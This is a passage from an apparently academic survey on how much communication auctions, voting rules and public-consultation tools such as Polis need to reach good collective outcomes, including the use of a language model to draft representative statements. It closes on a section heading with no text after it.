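*Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* (Rubinstein and Singla, 2026) traces progress for XOS bidders from a ratio of order √L in 2005, where L is the number of items, to (log log L)² in 2021. Its new mechanism achieves order log log L. For a million items, these ratios are about 1,000, 19 and 4, ignoring constants. If buyers' valuations come from independent probability distributions and the seller has samples from them, a truthful mechanism can secure nearly half of the greatest expected welfare, and the number of samples needed per buyer grows only like log log L.

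Rubinstein and Singla aim for prices at which each item sells about half the time. If an item sells, its price contributes to welfare. If it doesn't, the buyer who should have received it could have bought it and must have preferred something else. Selling about half the time balances the two cases well enough to secure nearly half of the welfare. An earlier method tried to find a single list of prices at which every item sold exactly half the time. Rubinstein and Singla instead choose at random among many price lists and require each item to sell half the time only approximately and on average, which is much easier to learn from samples.

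For two submodular bidders, giving every item to one of them by coin toss secures at least half of the maximum welfare on average. No truthful mechanism with polynomial communication was known to do better until 2026, when Qiu found one that secures 61.8% on average and makes honesty a dominant strategy. It gives some of the items away at random. For each remaining item, both bidders report how much that item alone would add to what they have already received, and the one who reports more may buy it at the price the other reported. These prices work well when a bundle is worth nearly the sum of its items' values, and the random gifts work well in other cases.

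### People who know one another's preferences

*Nash implementation with little communication* (Segal, 2010) describes a mechanism that leads selfish people to a Pareto efficient outcome with very little communication. Pareto efficient is used here in the weaker sense that no alternative is better for everyone. The mechanism applies to groups of at least three people who all know one another's preferences, while the centre does not know them.

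First, three designated people each name an alternative, and everyone names a number from 1 to n. If the three agree on an alternative x and everyone says 1, the group gets x. If one person breaks the agreement, she can challenge x by proposing another alternative, y. The three, excluding the challenger if she is one of them, see y but not who proposed it. Each must list at least one person whose challenge should succeed. If their lists match, the group gets y if the challenger is listed and x if she is not. If the lists differ, the challenger chooses the alternative. If several people break the agreement, the numbers they named determine who chooses the outcome.

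Suppose everyone prefers y to x, so x is inefficient. The list for y must include someone, and that person would gain by challenging, so agreement on x cannot be an equilibrium. If x is efficient, then for any alternative y, at least one person does not prefer y to x. The three can choose to list only such people, so nobody can gain by challenging successfully.

Describing any play of this mechanism with n people takes at most five alternatives and another 4n log₂ n bits, with the logarithm rounded up. For ten people and a trillion alternatives, that is at most 360 bits. A mechanism in which everyone speaks once, at the same time, would need more than 3 trillion bits to achieve the same result. Segal shows how to reduce the challenge mechanism from three stages to two by asking people to say in advance what they would do later. They then have to describe 2n + 3 alternatives, which raises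 the maximum in this example to 1,080 bits.

The saving depends on the assumption that everyone already knows everyone's preferences. An honest group would then need only 40 bits, because any member could name an efficient alternative. The remaining bits, a small number here, are needed because people are selfish. The mechanism also relies on people reaching an equilibrium. Many alternatives may be efficient, and the rules don't help the three designated people settle on the same one.

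Segal concludes that groups need to reveal prices because knowledge is dispersed, not because people are selfish. Even selfish people can reach an efficient outcome without revealing supporting prices if they know one another's preferences. When preferences are private, even honest people cannot be sure of reaching an efficient outcome without revealing those prices, and selfishness can greatly increase the communication required, as in Rubinstein and colleagues' 13-bit example. Partners in a small firm may know one another well enough to use Segal's mechanism, but companies bidding for radio licences usually keep their valuations secret.

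## Trading bits for quality when choosing a winner, 2006–2025

Like an auctioneer, the organiser of an election can settle for a fixed share of the greatest possible welfare. She then no longer needs the exact Borda or Copeland winner, and she can design both the ballot and the way of counting it. But ordinary ballots don't show how strongly people feel.

Suppose 100 people choose between a bridge and a pool, and each person's values for the two add up to 1. The bridge wins by 51 votes to 49. If its supporters value the bridge at 0.51 and the pool at 0.49, while the pool's supporters value the pool at 1 and the bridge at 0, the bridge's total welfare is 26 and the pool's is 74. But the ballots would be the same if the bridge's supporters cared only about the bridge and the pool's supporters were almost indifferent. The bridge's total welfare would then be 75 and the pool's 25.

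Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced a measure of this loss in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* (2006). The distortion D of a voting rule is the worst-case ratio of the best possible welfare to the welfare of the alternative the rule chooses. As with an auction's approximation ratio, D uses average welfare if the rule chooses randomly, and a rule with D = 10 guarantees at least a tenth of the best possible welfare.

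Most of this research assumes, as in the example, that each person's values add up to 1. This gives everyone equal weight, but it treats someone with a lot at stake the same as someone with very little.

### What complete rankings can guarantee

In *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication*, Caragiannis and Procaccia (2010) give a short proof that plurality has a distortion of at most m². With n people and m alternatives, the winner gets at least n/m votes. Each of those voters values it at 1/m or more, because a favourite is worth at least the average. The winner's welfare is therefore at least n/m², and no alternative can have a welfare above n.

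Complete rankings hardly improve on this if the rule is deterministic. Suppose 900 people form nine groups of 100, and there are ten alternatives. Each group has its own favourite, and everyone ranks X second. If the rule chooses X, the winner may have a welfare of zero, because people may care only about their favourites. If the rule chooses the first group's favourite, that group may value all ten alternatives at 0.1 each, while everyone else values X and their own favourite at 0.5 each. The winner then has a welfare of 10 and X has 410, so D is at least 41. With m alternatives, the same construction gives a lower bound of about m²/2.

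Randomised rules can reduce the distortion to order √m. Craig Boutilier and colleagues proved that no rule based on rankings can do better, and Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2024), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, found one that achieves this order. Half the time, their rule picks an alternative at random. Otherwise, it draws a committee by lottery and picks one of its members at random. With 100 alternatives, the committee has ten members, and the lottery is designed so that, for any alternative, at most a tenth of the people, on average over the lottery, prefer it to all ten.

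Let w be the average value of the best alternative. Most people like some committee member at least as much as that alternative, and the exceptions reduce the average by at most 0.1. The ten members' values therefore add up to at least w − 0.1 per person on average, so a random member is worth at least w/10 − 0.01. A random alternative is worth exactly 0.01, since each person's values add up to 1. Choosing between the two by coin toss gives an average value of at least w/20, so D is at most 20, or 2√m.

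If the rule must make honest ranking optimal for voters, the best possible distortion here rises only to order √(m log m). These growth rates are less informative for small elections, such as a choice among a few shortlisted job candidates. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) therefore studies how to find a rule's exact distortion and how to find the rule with the lowest distortion.

### Rough values in place of rankings

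A ranking of 1,000 alternatives takes 8,529 bits. Many of those bits record the order of alternatives the voter hardly cares about, and none record how much she cares about any of them. In a 2019 paper, Mandal and colleagues asked what ballot would make the best use of a given number of bits. They treated a question as a way of dividing all possible valuations into groups, with the voter's answer showing which group contains hers. Asking for a favourite and asking for a ranking are two ways to divide them, but a designer can divide them in any way.

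A deterministic rule can guarantee nothing if the ballot allows fewer than m possible answers. Suppose each voter cares about only one alternative. Some two voters with different favourites must then give the same answer. If everybody gives that answer, the centre can't tell which of the two alternatives they all want, and whatever it chooses may be worthless to all of them. With exactly m answers, no ballot does better than order m², the same as plurality. A randomized rule can't get below order m with m answers, and it could achieve that by picking an alternative at random without using the ballots.

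If each voter names her favourite and adds one bit about its value, the distortion falls from order m² to order m√m, where m is the number of alternatives. With 100 alternatives, each voter could use that bit to report whether the value is above 0.1, which would reduce the distortion from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants.

With longer ballots, voters can report the rough value of every alternative. For 1,000 alternatives, the centre could use one band for values up to a millionth and ten more bands up to 1, with the top of each about four times the bottom. Placing an alternative in one of the eleven bands takes about 3.5 bits, so the whole ballot takes about 3,460 bits. The centre counts every value as if it were at the top of its band and chooses the alternative with the highest total. Except for the tiny values in the lowest band, this overestimates each value by at most a factor of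 four, so D is less than 4. A ranking takes more than twice as many bits, and D is still of order √m, about 32, even with a randomised rule.

If the centre accepts D = 10, voters can leave out most of the alternatives. Each voter could list her 125 favourites and give their values to within 10%. The centre then sees only the part of the best alternative's welfare that comes from voters who listed it. If the unseen part is U, the listed values add up to at least 125U, because a voter who did not list the best alternative must value each of her 125 listed alternatives at least as much. These values are spread over 1,000 alternatives, so at least one alternative has a visible total of at least U/8. U is therefore at most eight times the highest visible total, and the best alternative's true welfare is at most nine times that total. Rounding raises the factor to just under ten. This ballot takes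 about 1,440 bits, a sixth as many as a ranking.

### The best possible exchange rate

The 2019 paper left a gap between what its ballots achieved and what it could prove impossible. Mandal, Shah and Woodruff (2020), in *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting*, closed it, apart from logarithmic factors. To guarantee distortion D, each voter must send about

- m/D bits if the question is fixed in advance;
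- m/D³ bits if the centre draws the question at random and then puts the same one to everyone.

For 1,000 alternatives and D = 10, these formulas give 100 bits and 1 bit.

The simplest way to randomize the question is to ask every voter about the same random selection of alternatives, but this saves only logarithmic factors. In the better rule, the centre publishes a random plus or minus sign for each alternative, and each voter reports the sum of her values for the plus alternatives minus the sum of her values for the rest. Adding up these reports gives the centre the group's total welfare for the plus alternatives minus its total welfare for the rest, although nobody reported a value for any single alternative.

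Computer scientists had developed this technique for data streams too long to store. The centre can use a moderate number of such sums to draw one alternative at random, with probability proportional to the square of its welfare, and to estimate that welfare to within a factor of two. The rule makes 4m/D³ independent draws and chooses the alternative with the highest estimate.

With 1,000 alternatives and D = 10, that means four draws. An alternative's share is its squared welfare divided by the sum of all the alternatives' squared welfares. If the best alternative's share is at least 7.5%, the four draws include it more than a quarter of the time. If its share is smaller, at least half of all draws produce an alternative with a share of at least 1/2,000, because the alternatives below that level have a combined share of at most half. Such an alternative has at least 1/150 of the best alternative's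 squared welfare, and so at least 8% of its welfare. In both cases the average result is within a constant factor of the intended tenth of the best alternative's welfare.

The figure of 1 bit is misleading because each draw takes on the order of (log m)³ bits. If we include the logarithms but still omit the constants, the upper bounds are 664 bits for the fixed question and 990 for the random one, so randomness may save no bits here. It has an advantage when D is larger. With a million alternatives and D = 100, the same formulas give about 110,000 bits for the fixed question and 7,900 for the random one.

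The lower bounds come from set disjointness. Suppose each of 20 people lists 30 of 1,000 alternatives, valuing each at 1/30 and the rest at 0. Either no two lists overlap, or exactly one alternative is on every list and the lists are otherwise disjoint. A shared alternative has a welfare of 20/30, and every other alternative has at most 1/30. If there is a shared alternative, a rule with D = 10 must achieve a tenth of its welfare, 2/30, on average, so it must choose that alternative with a probability of at least 1/19. The 20 people can then find out whether their lists overlap by repeating the election often enough and asking everyone whether each winner is on their list, so the repeated elections must take at least as many bits as the disjointness problem, apart from the few used to check the winners.

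With a fixed question, they need to answer only once. The centre can calculate from their answers which alternatives the rule would choose with a probability of at least 1/19, and there are at most 19 to check. This removes one factor of D from the argument. The calculation also makes the procedure deterministic. Disjointness takes more bits without randomness, so this removes a second factor of D, and the two bounds therefore differ by D².

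### Choosing several alternatives

A group may want to choose k alternatives instead of one, for example when it elects a committee. Mandal, Shah and Woodruff count each person's value for her favourite member of the chosen set. They show that each voter then needs to send only about m/(kD) bits with a fixed question and m/(kD³) with a random one. A larger set also raises the best possible welfare, against which the rule is measured, so it wasn't obvious that the task would get easier.

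Complete rankings don't bring the same benefit. Allan Borodin and colleagues showed that when voters rank all m alternatives, the best possible distortion for a committee of k members is of order √m or m/k, whichever is smaller. With 100 alternatives, it stays of order 10 until the committee has more than ten members.

The rules that achieve the new bounds are not practical. The rule with a fixed question has a guarantee only if D is at least 144(log₂ m)⁴, which is 1.4 million for 1,000 alternatives. A random set of k alternatives achieves m/k without communication, so the guarantee improves on a random set only with tens of millions of alternatives. The lower bounds hold without this condition on D.

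### Different questions for different people

All these bounds assume that everyone answers the same question. Caragiannis and Procaccia had already shown how much changes without that assumption. In their method, each person votes for one alternative, chosen at random with probability equal to her value for it. Someone who values A at 0.6 and B at 0.4 votes for A with probability 0.6. An alternative's expected number of votes therefore equals its welfare, and in a large group the random errors mostly cancel out.

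With 20 alternatives and a million voters, the theorem gives D ≤ 1.07. Each voter sends 4.3 bits, the same amount as naming a favourite, but D can be of order 400 if voters just name their favourites.

This amounts to asking different people different questions. The centre could send each person a random number between 0 and 1, and someone with the values above would vote for A if her number was below 0.6. Among a thousand people with these values, about 600 would vote for A if each received a separate random number, but all would vote for B if everyone received the same number, say 0.7.

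The method needs many voters. Caragiannis and Procaccia give the example of a team of Mars rovers choosing among a million plans. Each rover would send 20 bits instead of the 20 million needed to report a value for every plan. But their guarantee of constant distortion requires on the order of m ln m voters for m alternatives, which here means about 14 million rovers.

Other methods need even less information from each person. In a method by Umang Bhaskar, Varsha Dani and Abheek Ghosh, each person reports which alternatives are worth more to them than a threshold picked at random for that person. The method achieves constant distortion with a total number of bits that doesn't grow with the number of voters.

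Mandal and colleagues defend the common ballot as natural and as the usual practice in real elections. People also have good reason to dislike the alternative, in which a voter who prefers A would have to vote for B two times in five, based on a random number, even though she could do better for herself by ignoring it. This objection would not apply to software agents built to cooperate.

### A few numbers on top of a ranking

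Fewer bits don't always mean less effort, and many people find it easier to rank alternatives than to give them numerical values. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) therefore assumes that the centre already has everyone's ranking, and counts how many values the centre must also ask for.

A ranking makes these questions more informative, because values never rise from one place to the next. Suppose a voter has ranked 1,000 alternatives and values the first at 0.2. The centre can find where her values drop below 0.1 by asking about the middle of the list, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on, which takes about ten questions. It can then search for the drop below 0.05. About ten such searches, or 100 questions, determine all the values that matter to within a factor of two. In general, order (log m)² questions per person give constant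 distortion, and order log m questions give distortion of √m.

The answers don't have to be exact, because errors within a constant factor worsen only the constants in the guarantees. If the centre assumes that each person's values add up to 1, it can also ask questions such as "is A at least twice as good to you as B?" instead of asking for numbers.

In *Every Bit Helps*, Ebadian and Shah (2025) showed that if the centre asks each person for a small, fixed number t of values, the best possible distortion is of order m^(1/t), where m is the number of alternatives and there are at least m people. For 1,000 alternatives, that is 1,000 with one question, 32 with two and 10 with three, ignoring constants. The rule that achieves this is deterministic and doesn't need values to add up to 1. It first asks each person for the value of her favourite alternative. It then gives more weight to people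 who reported high values, selects a small committee that represents the weighted group well, and asks each person about her favourite member.

Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023), in *Beyond the worst case*, proved that a deterministic rule must ask each person at least on the order of log m questions to achieve constant distortion. There is still a gap between this lower bound and the (log m)² questions per person with which Amanatidis and colleagues achieved it.

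Caragiannis and Fehrs also found that rankings need not do better on average than in the worst case. In their example, each person values each alternative at either 0 or 1, independently, and a value of 1 is so rare that there is only about one in the whole electorate. Rankings almost never reveal where it is, so every rule that uses only rankings has an average distortion of order m. Asking each person a single value question reduces this to a constant. The example is extreme. For some other distributions, such as values equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, even a blind choice achieves at least half of the best welfare on average.

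### When preferences reflect distances

The worst cases cannot occur when people's costs are distances. Suppose Ann and Bob must choose between two sites for a clinic, 10 km apart, and each wants the nearer one. Ann prefers the first site and Bob the second, and the centre picks the first. At worst, Bob lives at the second site and Ann lives halfway between them. Their distances to the chosen site then total 5 + 10 = 15 km, and their distances to the other site total 5 + 0 = 5 km, so the ratio is 3. If their costs could be any numbers, the ratio would have no limit, as *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting* (2026) shows with a similar example.

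In this model, people and alternatives are points in a space, and the distance between a person and an alternative measures how bad the alternative is for that person. The distances may represent differences of opinion and only have to obey the triangle inequality, meaning a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Distortion is now the total distance from all the people to the chosen alternative, divided by the smallest such total for any alternative.

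With complete rankings, a deterministic rule can achieve a distortion of D = 3 for any number of alternatives, and no deterministic rule can guarantee less. For randomised rules, *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) puts the best possible value between 2.1126 and 2.1248. Even choosing the favourite of one random voter gives an expected distortion below 3.

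In *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting*, Kempe (2020) notes that a voting rule can easily have any two of three properties: low distortion, short ballots and no randomness. He proved that it can't have all three if everyone votes once, at the same time. Without randomness, a rule for m alternatives with b bits per voter has distortion of at least (2m − 4)/b − 1. For 1,000 alternatives and 100 bits, that is about 19. If voters use the 100 bits to list their ten favourites in order, distortion is at least 199. Kempe left open whether a different 100-bit ballot could get close to 19.

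Voting in several rounds avoids this limit. In Plurality Veto, each alternative starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. Voters then take turns removing a point from their least favourite alternative that still has points, and the last alternative with points left wins. This achieves D = 3 with about 2 log₂ m bits per voter, but voters have to wait for one another.

*Tree Plurality Veto* (Chen, Cheng and Wang, 2026) shortens the wait by letting groups of voters hold small elections in parallel and sending the winners on to the next round. With r rounds, D is at most 2r − 1. For 1,000 alternatives and three rounds, a voter names her favourite and then twice ranks up to 32 alternatives. This takes about 245 bits, compared with 8,529 for a full ranking, and guarantees that D is at most 5. *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls* (Frank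 and Peters, 2026) needs only two rounds: a poll of first choices, then an approval vote by people who have seen the poll's result. This guarantees a slightly better D, at most about 4.24, but takes about 1,010 bits.

### A few comparisons per person

Consultation websites and developers of AI systems often ask each person for only a few pairwise comparisons. *Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons* (Ebadian, Halpern and Micha, 2024) shows that with t comparisons per person, the best possible distortion in the distance model is of order m/t.

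A simple count proves the lower bound. Suppose 10,000 people each make ten pairwise comparisons among 1,000 alternatives. Each of the 100,000 comparisons involves two alternatives, so an alternative appears in 200 comparisons on average. Some alternative Z must therefore be shown to at most 200 people, and at least 9,800 people have revealed nothing about it.

If the centre chooses Z, those 9,800 people may all be at distance 2 from Z and 0 from every other alternative, while the 200 are at distance 1 from every alternative. Z then has a total cost of 19,800 and every other alternative has a total cost of 200, so the ratio is 99. If the centre rejects Z, the 9,800 may instead be at distance 0 from Z and 2 from every other alternative, which gives the same ratio. The argument holds even if the centre divides the 100,000 comparisons unequally or chooses each one based on all earlier answers.

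Their best method runs a series of small elections. With the same numbers, it divides the people into 100 groups of 100. The first group considers 11 alternatives. Half its members name their favourites, and nearly all the others then veto alternatives as in Plurality Veto. The winner then faces ten new alternatives in the next group's election. Nobody is consulted more than once, and D is at most 601. This is about six times the lower bound, but it grows at the same rate.

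The result depends on whether later questions can take account of earlier answers. The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

| Questions can depend on other people's answers | Questions can depend on the person's own answers | D grows like | m = 1,000, t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | m/t | 100 |
| Yes | No | m/t | 100 |
| No | Yes | m²/t² | 10,000 |
| No | No | m²/t | 100,000 |

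Other people's answers matter far more than one's own because they show which alternatives are still worth asking about. A centre that questions everyone at the same time can't use this information.

### Why the size of the population doesn't matter

For deterministic protocols, the total number of bits grows with the number of people, n. Chen and colleagues prove that any deterministic protocol with a distortion of D in the distance model takes at least 2n/(D + 1) bits in total, even with two alternatives and unlimited rounds. For a million people and D = 3, that is half a million bits. If the centre hears from fewer people, all the others may want the alternative it rejects.

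Choosing the respondents at random removes this problem. Suppose the centre asks N randomly chosen people for their values, each between 0 and 1, and takes the average for each alternative. By a standard inequality, the probability that the sample average for one alternative is wrong by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2Nε²), where e is about 2.718. For m alternatives, the probability that any of the averages is that far out is at most m times as large. To keep it below δ, the centre needs

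N = ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²)

respondents. The size of the population does not appear in this formula. With 20 alternatives, an error of 0.05 and a 1% chance of failure, N is about 1,660. The alternative with the highest sample average is then within 0.1 of the best. Doubling the number of alternatives adds only about 140 people, while halving the permitted error quadruples the sample.

Guaranteeing a bound on D requires a larger sample. If each person's values add up to 1, the best of 20 alternatives has an average value of at least 0.05. If the error in each estimated average is at most 0.0125, the winner's true average is at most 0.025 below the best. That gap is at most half of the best average, so D is at most 2. This takes about 26,500 respondents in any large country, though some towns have fewer people than that. Mandal, Shah and Woodruff use the same principle in their rules for choosing k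 alternatives, where a random sample of m⁴ voters can represent any larger electorate.

In the distance model, asking a handful of people can be enough to choose a good alternative. Letting one random voter choose gives a good result on average but is risky. If 99% of people live at A and 1% at B, the voter chooses B once in a hundred times, and the total distance is then 99 times the minimum. *Concentration of Distortion* (Fain, Fan and Munagala, 2020) reduces this risk by asking several random people for their favourites and then holding a vote on those alternatives under Copeland's rule. In a large population with ten proposers, the probability that the winner's total distance is more than 22 times the minimum is at most (11/22)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Each further proposer halves this bound, regardless of the number of people or alternatives. If only the sampled people vote, a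 sample nearly twice as large is enough for a similar guarantee.

Sampling does not reduce the work for each respondent. In the calculation with 20 alternatives, every respondent puts a value on all 20. With 5,000 alternatives, the formula gives a sample of only about 2,800 people, but each would have to put a value on all 5,000.

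## Consultations with more statements than anyone can read, 2021–2026

Nobody can put a value on each of 5,000 proposals, but most people can say whether they agree with ten of them. Polis, an open-source website for public consultations that began in 2012, relies on this. Participants write short statements about a topic and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements, one at a time. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues describe in *Polis* (2021) how Taiwan used the website in 2015 to consult the public about the ride-sharing company Uber. Close to 2,000 people took part, including taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. The participants split into a camp for Uber and a camp against it, but both wanted drivers to carry liability insurance.

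*Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) reports 197 statements in that consultation and an average of 10.57 votes per participant, so the average participant voted on about 5% of the statements. A vote with three possible answers carries at most 1.6 bits. The average participant therefore sent at most about 17 bits, compared with 312 for voting on every statement. At a conference in Oxford in 2026, 61 people cast 551 votes on 20 statements, according to Civic AI Conference's *Community Voices on AI* (2026). That is about nine votes per person, nearly as many as in Taiwan, but enough to cover almost half of the statements.

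Plurality voting would not work here, because when each participant votes on only part of the list, the winner can remain unknown however many people take part. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* proves that instant-runoff voting has a similar problem. Agree-or-disagree votes avoid it, because their meaning does not depend on which other statements the participant has seen.

Polis now chooses the next statement by a weighted lottery, a feature it did not yet have in 2015. The weight of a statement is

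[A × (1 − P) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²,

where A is the estimated share of voters who agree, P is the share who pass, E measures how much a vote on the statement helps to place someone among the opinion groups, and N is the number of votes so far. The last factor is 9 for a statement with no votes and 2 for one with 15, so the new statement is about 20 times as likely to appear if the other factors are equal. Frequent passes count against a statement because they suggest unclear wording. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* notes a possible drawback, which is that people may also pass on expert opinions because of the technical language.

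### What the most popular statements leave out

If 51% of participants agree with one set of ten statements and 49% agree with a different ten, a list of the ten most popular statements contains only the majority's. Polis shows such a list, but it also sorts participants into two to five opinion groups and displays statements that distinguish each group from the rest. It separately scores each statement by multiplying the groups' estimated rates of agreement, so a statement scores well only if every group tends to agree with it. These methods have worked well in practice, but they guarantee nothing to a minority that the sorting fails to identify.

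Halpern and colleagues borrow a guarantee called *justified representation* from research on electing committees. If n people choose k statements, a group of at least n/k people is large enough to deserve one of them. Whenever all members of such a group agree with some statement, at least one member must agree with a statement on the list. With 1,000 participants and a list of ten, this applies to any 100 people who all agree with some statement, whether or not anyone has identified them as a group.

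The condition is weak because it can be met even if the 490 people in the example get only one of the ten statements. *Extended justified representation* gives larger groups more protection. If ℓn/k people all agree with the same ℓ statements, at least one of them must agree with ℓ or more of the statements on the list. This entitles the 490 people to four statements.

Proportional approval voting satisfies both conditions. For each participant, a list earns 1 point for the first statement she agrees with, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and the rule chooses the list with the highest average. In the example, ten statements from the majority's set score 1.49 points per participant, while five from each set score 2.28. But calculating these scores requires knowing which statements the same people agree with, and when everyone votes on only a few statements, there may be many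 combinations that no single participant has voted on in full.

### Ballots fixed in advance

To find out how serious this problem is, Halpern and colleagues first give the organiser an unrealistic advantage. In what they call an exact query, she picks up to t statements and learns how many people in the entire population agree with each combination of them. One person's votes reveal less than an exact query, so if she needs too many exact queries, she will also need too many real participants.

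Suppose k = 2 and t = 2, and half of the participants agree only with statement A, while the other half agree only with B and C. Each half is entitled to a statement, so the list must contain A and either B or C. Each of the three has 50% support, so an organiser who has never asked about two of them together can't tell which one is A.

If she has to choose all her questions in advance and they cover fewer than one in 18 of the possible pairs, the chance that they include AB, AC or BC is at most 3/18, or 1/6. Otherwise she has to guess, and two of the three possible lists are right, so her chance of success is at most 1/6 + 2/3 = 5/6. With 197 statements there are 19,306 pairs, so even with exact answers to 1,000 questions she fails at least one time in six.

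Longer ballots help with this example, since a ballot of 20 statements covers 190 pairs at once. But Halpern and colleagues found electorates in which the organiser learns nothing from pairs either. With k = 6, their construction has seven hidden statements. A third of the participants support each one, and a ninth support both statements in any pair of them. The list must include one of the seven, and the organiser can identify it only by asking about at least three of them together, so the number of queries must grow like m³.

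A computer search found worse electorates, which raised the bound to order m¹¹ for a suitable list length. In these electorates, a ballot is useful only if it includes at least eleven of the hidden statements. With 197 statements and 20 votes per person, it would take about two trillion ballots for every set of eleven statements to appear together on at least one ballot. Real opinions are unlikely to follow such a pattern, so fixed ballots may often produce a fair list, but they can't guarantee one.

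### Letting earlier votes choose later questions

An organiser who can choose each question after seeing the previous answers solves the example with A, B and C in at most 100 exact queries. Ninety-nine queries cover all 197 statements and show which three have support. She then asks about two of the three. If the same people agree with both, they are B and C, so she lists one of them with the remaining statement. If different people agree with them, she lists both.

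The general method starts with any k statements. Each query covers these k and up to t − k others, and the queries continue until every statement has been covered. The organiser then adds the statement that would raise the proportional approval score the most, drops the one whose removal lowers the score the least, and repeats the process with the new list. When no further statement would add at least 1/k of a point per participant, the list is guaranteed to satisfy extended justified representation.

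The score can't exceed 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which grows like log k. Each swap raises it by at least 1/k², so there can be at most about k² log k swaps. Checking all the statements before each swap takes O(m) queries, so the total is O(mk² log k). For a list of five from 197 statements, with 20 votes per ballot, the exact bound is 742 queries.

With real participants, the organiser has to estimate the score from a sample. Detecting a gain as small as 1/k² takes on the order of k⁴ log m people for each query, which raises the total to O(mk⁶ log k log m). In the same example, the theorem requires about 4.3 billion participants for the organiser to be 95% sure of a fair list. If the guarantee covers only groups twice as large, the number falls to about 13 million, still more than half the population of Taiwan.

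These numbers are large partly because the method discards all earlier votes after each swap and shows unpromising statements as often as promising ones. Halpern and colleagues also designed a version that reuses old votes, concentrates on promising statements and makes a swap as soon as the evidence is strong enough. They tested it on 13 Polis discussions with between 87 and 1,000 participants and between 31 and 1,719 statements, choosing lists of five, seven and ten statements. Each simulated participant voted on 20 statements.

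The improved method reached the level that certifies extended justified representation in 83% of the tests, and at least three quarters of that level in all of them. Choosing the most popular statements fell short in 38% of the tests, even with everyone's votes on every statement. These results are encouraging, but a statistical model supplied most of the votes because the original participants had skipped most statements, and actual people may be less predictable. Halpern and colleagues also removed statements with more than 60% support, since these would have made a fair list too easy to find.

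A test using votes from Reddit, a discussion website where users vote on comments, shows that a list of the most popular comments can poorly represent many voters. The test combined a general political forum with a conservative one, for a total of 608 voters and 2,135 comments. About 60% of voters liked at least seven of the ten most popular comments, but about 25% liked at most one. With proportional approval voting, less than 10% of voters liked at most one of the selected comments. The adaptive method came close to this result although each voter judged fewer than 1% of the comments.

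A platform that uses this method must let it choose at least some of the statements that people see. Too few people may be left to vote on statements submitted late, so Halpern and colleagues suggest a deadline for submissions. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists adaptive questions for more ambitious kinds of representation as future work.

### Statements that nobody has written yet

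Even a fair list may be a poor one if no participant has written the statement that a group would most like. Language models can write new statements, but the participants haven't voted on those. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, propose to let a model do both jobs, through two kinds of query:

- A discriminative query predicts how highly a given person would rate a given statement, based on what she has written about the topic.
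- A generative query takes a group of people and a number r, and produces the statement whose r-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible.

Suppose five statements should represent 100 people. The procedure queries the model for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. The model then predicts everyone's rating of that statement, and the procedure assigns it to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings and sets them aside. It repeats these steps with the remaining 80 people, then with 60, 40 and 20. This takes five generative queries and 300 predictions, and the people answer no further questions.

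The result satisfies what Fish and colleagues call *balanced justified representation*. Each of the k statements is assigned to an equal share of the n people. The condition fails if at least n/k people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level but all rate their assigned statements below it. The other statement can be anything someone could write, not just one from an existing list.

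To prove this, suppose 20 people in the example would all give some unwritten statement at least 5 points. When the first of them receives a statement, all 20 are still waiting, so the model could produce a statement that at least 20 people rate 5 or higher. It chooses the best possible statement by that measure, so everyone who receives it, including this member of the group, must rate it 5 or higher.

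The guarantee therefore assumes that the model predicts every rating correctly and finds the best of all possible statements. It also assumes that the model can take in everyone's opinions at once. Fish and colleagues show that with 10,000 people and ten statements, no number of generative queries can guarantee even ordinary justified representation if each query covers at most 900 people. With 1,250 people per query, the procedure may need more than 10³⁵ queries. In these examples, the few statements that many people like are hidden among a huge number with narrower appeal.

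Real opinions probably have more structure. Fish and colleagues measure this by the size of the largest group in which, for every possible subset, some statement would appeal to exactly those members. If that number is small, a random sample can stand in for the whole population. The sample size grows like k⁴ but doesn't depend on n, so the procedure could work for a country as well as a town. But even with five statements and opinions that vary along only three dimensions, the formula gives a sample of thousands of people before including its unstated constant.

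### Five statements about abortion

Fish and colleagues tested the procedure in August 2024 with 100 US residents and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants took a median of 26 minutes to answer open questions about abortion, sum up their position in three sentences, and rate five example statements from 0 to 6. This is more work than filling in a short ballot, but participants do it only once, and the method relies on the model to make use of their long answers.

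To test the predictions, Fish and colleagues hid one of each person's five ratings and asked the model to predict it. The average error was 0.93 points. When two hidden ratings differed, the model ordered them correctly 86.7% of the time. Writing statements was harder because GPT-4o was bad at working out which people might agree with one another. The researchers therefore used a clustering program to pick likely groups, had the model write a statement for each, and used the predicted ratings to choose which statement to keep.

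A new sample of 100 people then rated the five resulting statements. Fish and colleagues matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Eighty-four people said their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

These figures partly reflect the matching, which gives people a statement they like if the list contains one. The elaborate procedure also added little to what the model could do by itself. When Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the responses and asked for five representative statements, 78 people gave their statement one of the top two ratings. The procedure did better on proportionality. For each list, the researchers looked for groups whose members would all have been better served by a statement from the other list. The largest such group had five people for the procedure's list and nine for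 the single prompt's. It would have taken a group of 20 to break the guarantee for either list.

For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't rely on the model. Participants would vote on the final list and on one another's statements, and the organisers would adopt the list only if none of those statements revealed a violation. As with supporting prices, people can check an outcome without repeating the search for it. But the check covers only statements that participants have written, and in a large consultation they would again have too many to read.

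### A word limit and a fallible model

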